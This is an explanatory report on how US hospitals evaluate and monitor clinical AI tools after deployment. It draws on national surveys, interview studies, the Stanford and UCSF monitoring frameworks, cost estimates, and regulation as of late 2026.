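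The newest monitoring figures are still from 2024. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed the 2025 round, which had 2,351 replies and a response rate of 55%, but they report only adoption, not evaluation or monitoring. Their main table shows 69% of hospitals using predictive AI and 77% using generative AI, up from about 32% for generative AI integrated with the EHR a year earlier. (One sentence of their text gives 66% for predictive AI, but that is the share using both.) Only 57% had predictive AI integrated with the EHR. That doesn't prove a fall from 71%, because the questionnaire began asking separately about tools inside and outside the EHR, and the researchers counted "don't know" as not using it.

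Everson and colleagues found that about 40% of hospitals were already using generative AI in 2024, whether or not they monitored most of their predictive models. Among hospitals that monitored most of their models, 39% planned to start using it the following year, compared with 18% of the others. The early adopters were therefore not especially well prepared to monitor the tools they had bought.

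Smaller surveys suggest that hospitals do more to check AI tools before launch than after. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* describes interviews with 25 health system executives by KLAS Research and a centre at UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital group. Twenty-three (92%) said they evaluated outside suppliers' AI tools before deployment, but only 11 had somewhere to test them, such as a copy of the live record system. Some said testing was difficult when the AI was embedded in a supplier's platform. With 25 executives, one answer changes a percentage by four points.

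The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) writes that most organizations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews rather than automated dashboards. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) goes further, saying that most deployed radiology AI lacks robust performance monitoring. The brief promotes a monitoring method, the five-network check for brain bleeds, but its claim is compatible with the national survey if "robust" means more than an occasional audit.

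### Twenty-one interviews

Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 people about who looks after clinical AI once it is running. Ten worked in clinical informatics, the field that manages hospital data and software. Five were legal, ethics or policy experts, three were computer scientists and three were clinicians. Two of the 21 worked outside the US, and all had some role in academic research. The researchers found the interviewees through personal contacts, academic websites and recommendations from earlier interviewees.

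Nearly everyone interviewed knew that models get worse, but most described improvised monitoring. The chief medical informatics officer of a large academic centre recalled that about five years earlier the hospital monitored nothing, so it decided to start by checking each model once a year. A physician at another centre said that staff launched a tool and at some later date compared its performance with the published results.

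One interviewee had a more developed routine, with drift calculations, thresholds that allowed for differences between Mondays and Fridays, and retraining when a model crossed them. But Owens and colleagues report that people who described such procedures also called them "pie in the sky", meaning things they would like to do. The team found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan at any institution, including large ones building their own models.

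Owens and colleagues also asked who should do the work, and most answers named someone else. A computer scientist thought machine-learning researchers lacked knowledge of clinical deployment. Hospital IT departments were too busy with old software. Clinicians were supposed to be the last safeguard, which a legal expert compared to sending every player except the goalkeeper off the football field. Another interviewee trained junior engineers who then left for better-paid jobs and took their knowledge of the models with them. Owens and colleagues call this a "responsibility vacuum".

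The team argues that hospitals neglect monitoring partly because an institution that never measures a model's failures is harder to hold liable for them. The interviews support a simpler explanation at least as well. People said they feared being left behind by competitors and had no staff to spare, and a hospital in that position would neglect monitoring even without a legal advantage. Interviews with hospital lawyers or finance directors could help separate the two explanations, but the sample included no finance staff and, as far as its job categories show, no one who decides a hospital's legal strategy.

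Several interviewees suggested adapting practices from outside machine learning. One wanted the equivalent of a car's service manual, with a fixed list of checks every three months. Another pointed to hospital laboratories. Under US law, a laboratory must validate a test locally even if the FDA has approved it, and must name a director who is responsible for the results. The director can delegate the work but remains responsible for it, so inspectors know whom to ask.

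### Do the interviews contradict the survey?

In the survey, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI reported evaluating or monitoring at least some of it after launch, while the interviews describe improvised checks with no one responsible for them. Both can be true because the survey measures how many hospitals do any checking, and the interviews show what that checking tends to involve. For example, the informatics officer whose hospital checked every model once a year could have accurately ticked "all models" on the survey.

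Differences between the hospitals don't explain the contrast well. The interviewees came mostly from academic institutions, and the survey suggests that large hospitals monitor more than small ones. If monitoring is improvised at academic institutions, it is unlikely to be more systematic at a small rural hospital.

The 2024 survey and the interviews seem to disagree more sharply about ownership, but the survey asked who was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, while the interviewees were describing who maintains it. In the survey, 97% of hospitals named at least one accountable person or group, and 74% named more than one. Hospitals most often named a dedicated committee or task force (66%) and least often named IT staff (41%). But a committee that meets monthly to approve models doesn't read error logs, and a hospital with four accountable groups may have nobody who checks the dashboard.

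The sample of 21 limits how far the findings of Owens and colleagues can be generalized. They report finding no structured programme, but Mayo had four data scientists checking one model on a rota by 2021, and other academic centres have since published plans. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* cites other interviews at academic medical centres, which found that arrangements were well-defined, emerging or dependent on personal relationships, and that money and infrastructure influenced which type a centre had. Well-organized monitoring therefore exists, but the interviews don't show how rare it is.

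### Stanford's plan

Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe the framework that Stanford Health Care uses for both predictive and generative AI. It sorts monitoring by what can go wrong:

- System integrity covers uptime, errors while the program runs, and side effects of changes elsewhere in the hospital's IT.
- Performance covers whether the system stays accurate as medical practice and its input data change.
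- Impact covers whether the system still benefits patients and clinicians.

Each monitoring plan states what to measure, when to review it, who must act when it changes, and what that person should do. The framework differs most from a dashboard in the last two items. The aim is to support decisions about whether to update, modify or retire a system, so a measurement that could never lead to such a decision has no obvious place in the plan.

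A plan of this kind for WardRisk might look like this. The entries are invented.

| Principle | Measure | Review | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Patients scored, as a share of patients on the ward | Every hour, automatically | Engineer on call | Restore the feed; warn the charge nurse after 30 minutes |
| System integrity | Share of patients with no lactate result | Every day | Data scientist | Ask the laboratory whether a test code has changed |
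| Performance | Deteriorations among patients who scored below 15%, against the number predicted | Every three months | Data scientist and a ward doctor | Check the inputs, then recalibrate |
| Impact | Share of pages that led to a new treatment | Every three months | Head of nursing | Change the threshold or retire WardRisk |

All 14 entries in Mayo's log would come under system integrity, including the troponin fault, since a new laboratory code is a change elsewhere in the hospital's IT. The principle of impact covers a different failure, in which WardRisk could run without a fault and rank patients well for years while doctors ignored its pages. The hospital could discover that the model was bringing no benefit only by measuring what happens after a page.

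Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the effort and cost are a problem for health systems with fewer resources than Stanford. They also report that people in a complex organization disagree about what success is. A head of nursing might want fewer pages and a sepsis committee more, so neither could decide alone what to put in the plan's "action" column.

### How UCSF chooses what to measure

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), has a programme that monitors AI across its health system. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* explains how the team chose its measures, starting with AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note.

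1. Staff searched the literature for measures that earlier studies had used, and sorted them under headings adapted from a federal guide to trustworthy AI.
2. A panel of AI officers, informatics specialists, data scientists, clinicians and researchers rated each measure from 1 to 9 for importance and for feasibility. Panelists could add measures of their own.
3. A measure went forward if it scored at least 7 for importance and at least 5 for feasibility.
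4. Small groups then specified which records to sample, where the data would come from and how to analyze them.
5. The whole panel met again to settle the final list before the health system adopted it.

The feasibility rule keeps the list short enough to use, which matters because so many monitoring plans are never carried out. But it can also exclude important measures that are hard to collect. For example, measuring how often a scribe writes down something the patient never said would require clinicians to compare notes with recordings, so the panel might score it 9 for importance and 3 for feasibility and reject it. The panel might accept time saved per note, with scores of 7 and 9. A hospital that follows this method should keep a list of the measures it rejected, as a record of the failures it has decided not to look for.

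UCSF describes its procedure on its web page but shares the measures only on request, so outsiders can't compare them with Stanford's plans from the page alone.

Other published advice overlaps heavily. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* found that 16 of 19 governance frameworks called for maintenance and monitoring. The Digital Medicine Society, a non-profit group, recommends a named steward for each model, a safety board, and a fixed sequence in which the hospital pauses a failing model, recalibrates it and finally retires it. The American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025) advises matching the amount of monitoring to the risk. IHI asks for less, but wants health systems at least to specify how often monitoring happens, what each report must measure and in what format, and which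 results force a decision on whether to keep the tool. A small hospital could write those requirements into a purchase contract without hiring anyone.

### Staff, money and results

The national survey doesn't cover how much time or money monitoring takes, so the best guide is still Mayo's routine, which takes 9 to 17 hours a year for one model. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals with any AI used it for about nine of the 16 purposes on the 2025 form. If each purpose needed one model and one routine like Mayo's, the checks would take 80 to 160 hours a year, or two to four weeks of one person's work. That seems manageable even for a modest hospital, but the estimate covers only the routine checks.

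Many hospital managers say they are short of resources. In a 2025 survey of health system finance chiefs, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*, 70% had some process for governing AI, up from 41% in 2024, but only half said they had enough resources to implement AI tools. The executives interviewed for KLAS and UPMC named limited resources, too little time and a shortage of specialists as their main barriers to adopting AI. One interviewee in the study by Owens and colleagues thought hospitals needed to create a new, well-paid job for maintaining models, because no existing role fitted.

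It is unclear whether the spending would help patients. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on deployed systems, found that monitoring was more useful when the hospital had linked it to corrective action and had people able to interpret the signals. That is a reasonable argument for Stanford's format, but the pattern comes from descriptive studies and doesn't show that patients did better. The national survey can't show this either, because it collects no outcomes and the hospitals that monitor are also larger and richer.

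A large health system could run a fair test of daily checks on its own models. It could choose ten of 20 models at random for daily checks, leave the others on their usual arrangements for a year, and then search the stored inputs and server records of all 20 for faults. Control Tower's log has about four faults a year, so 20 similar models would have nearly 80. With nearly 40 in each group, the system could compare how long faults lasted before somebody fixed them. This would show whether the checks shorten silent failures and by how much. Measuring deaths or complications would take far more patients.

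### What rules required in late 2026

Hospitals have had little legal pressure to monitor. In the US, the FDA regulates AI that counts as a medical device, but Owens and colleagues note that much of the AI in hospitals falls outside its authority. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, a federal health department rule required suppliers of certified record systems to give users the information they need to evaluate AI tools, but not to monitor the tools. The FDA has asked for views on how to evaluate AI devices after deployment. The American Hospital Association replied in December 2025 that standards should depend on risk and apply to the companies that make and sell the devices. In October 2026 the association sent the agency further recommendations on possible frameworks for regulating generative AI devices, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on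 regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

The EU's AI Act includes monitoring among its duties for high-risk systems, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). American accreditation addresses hospitals more directly. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance that recommends ongoing quality checks on AI tools after launch. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, also discusses the Joint Commission's certification rules.
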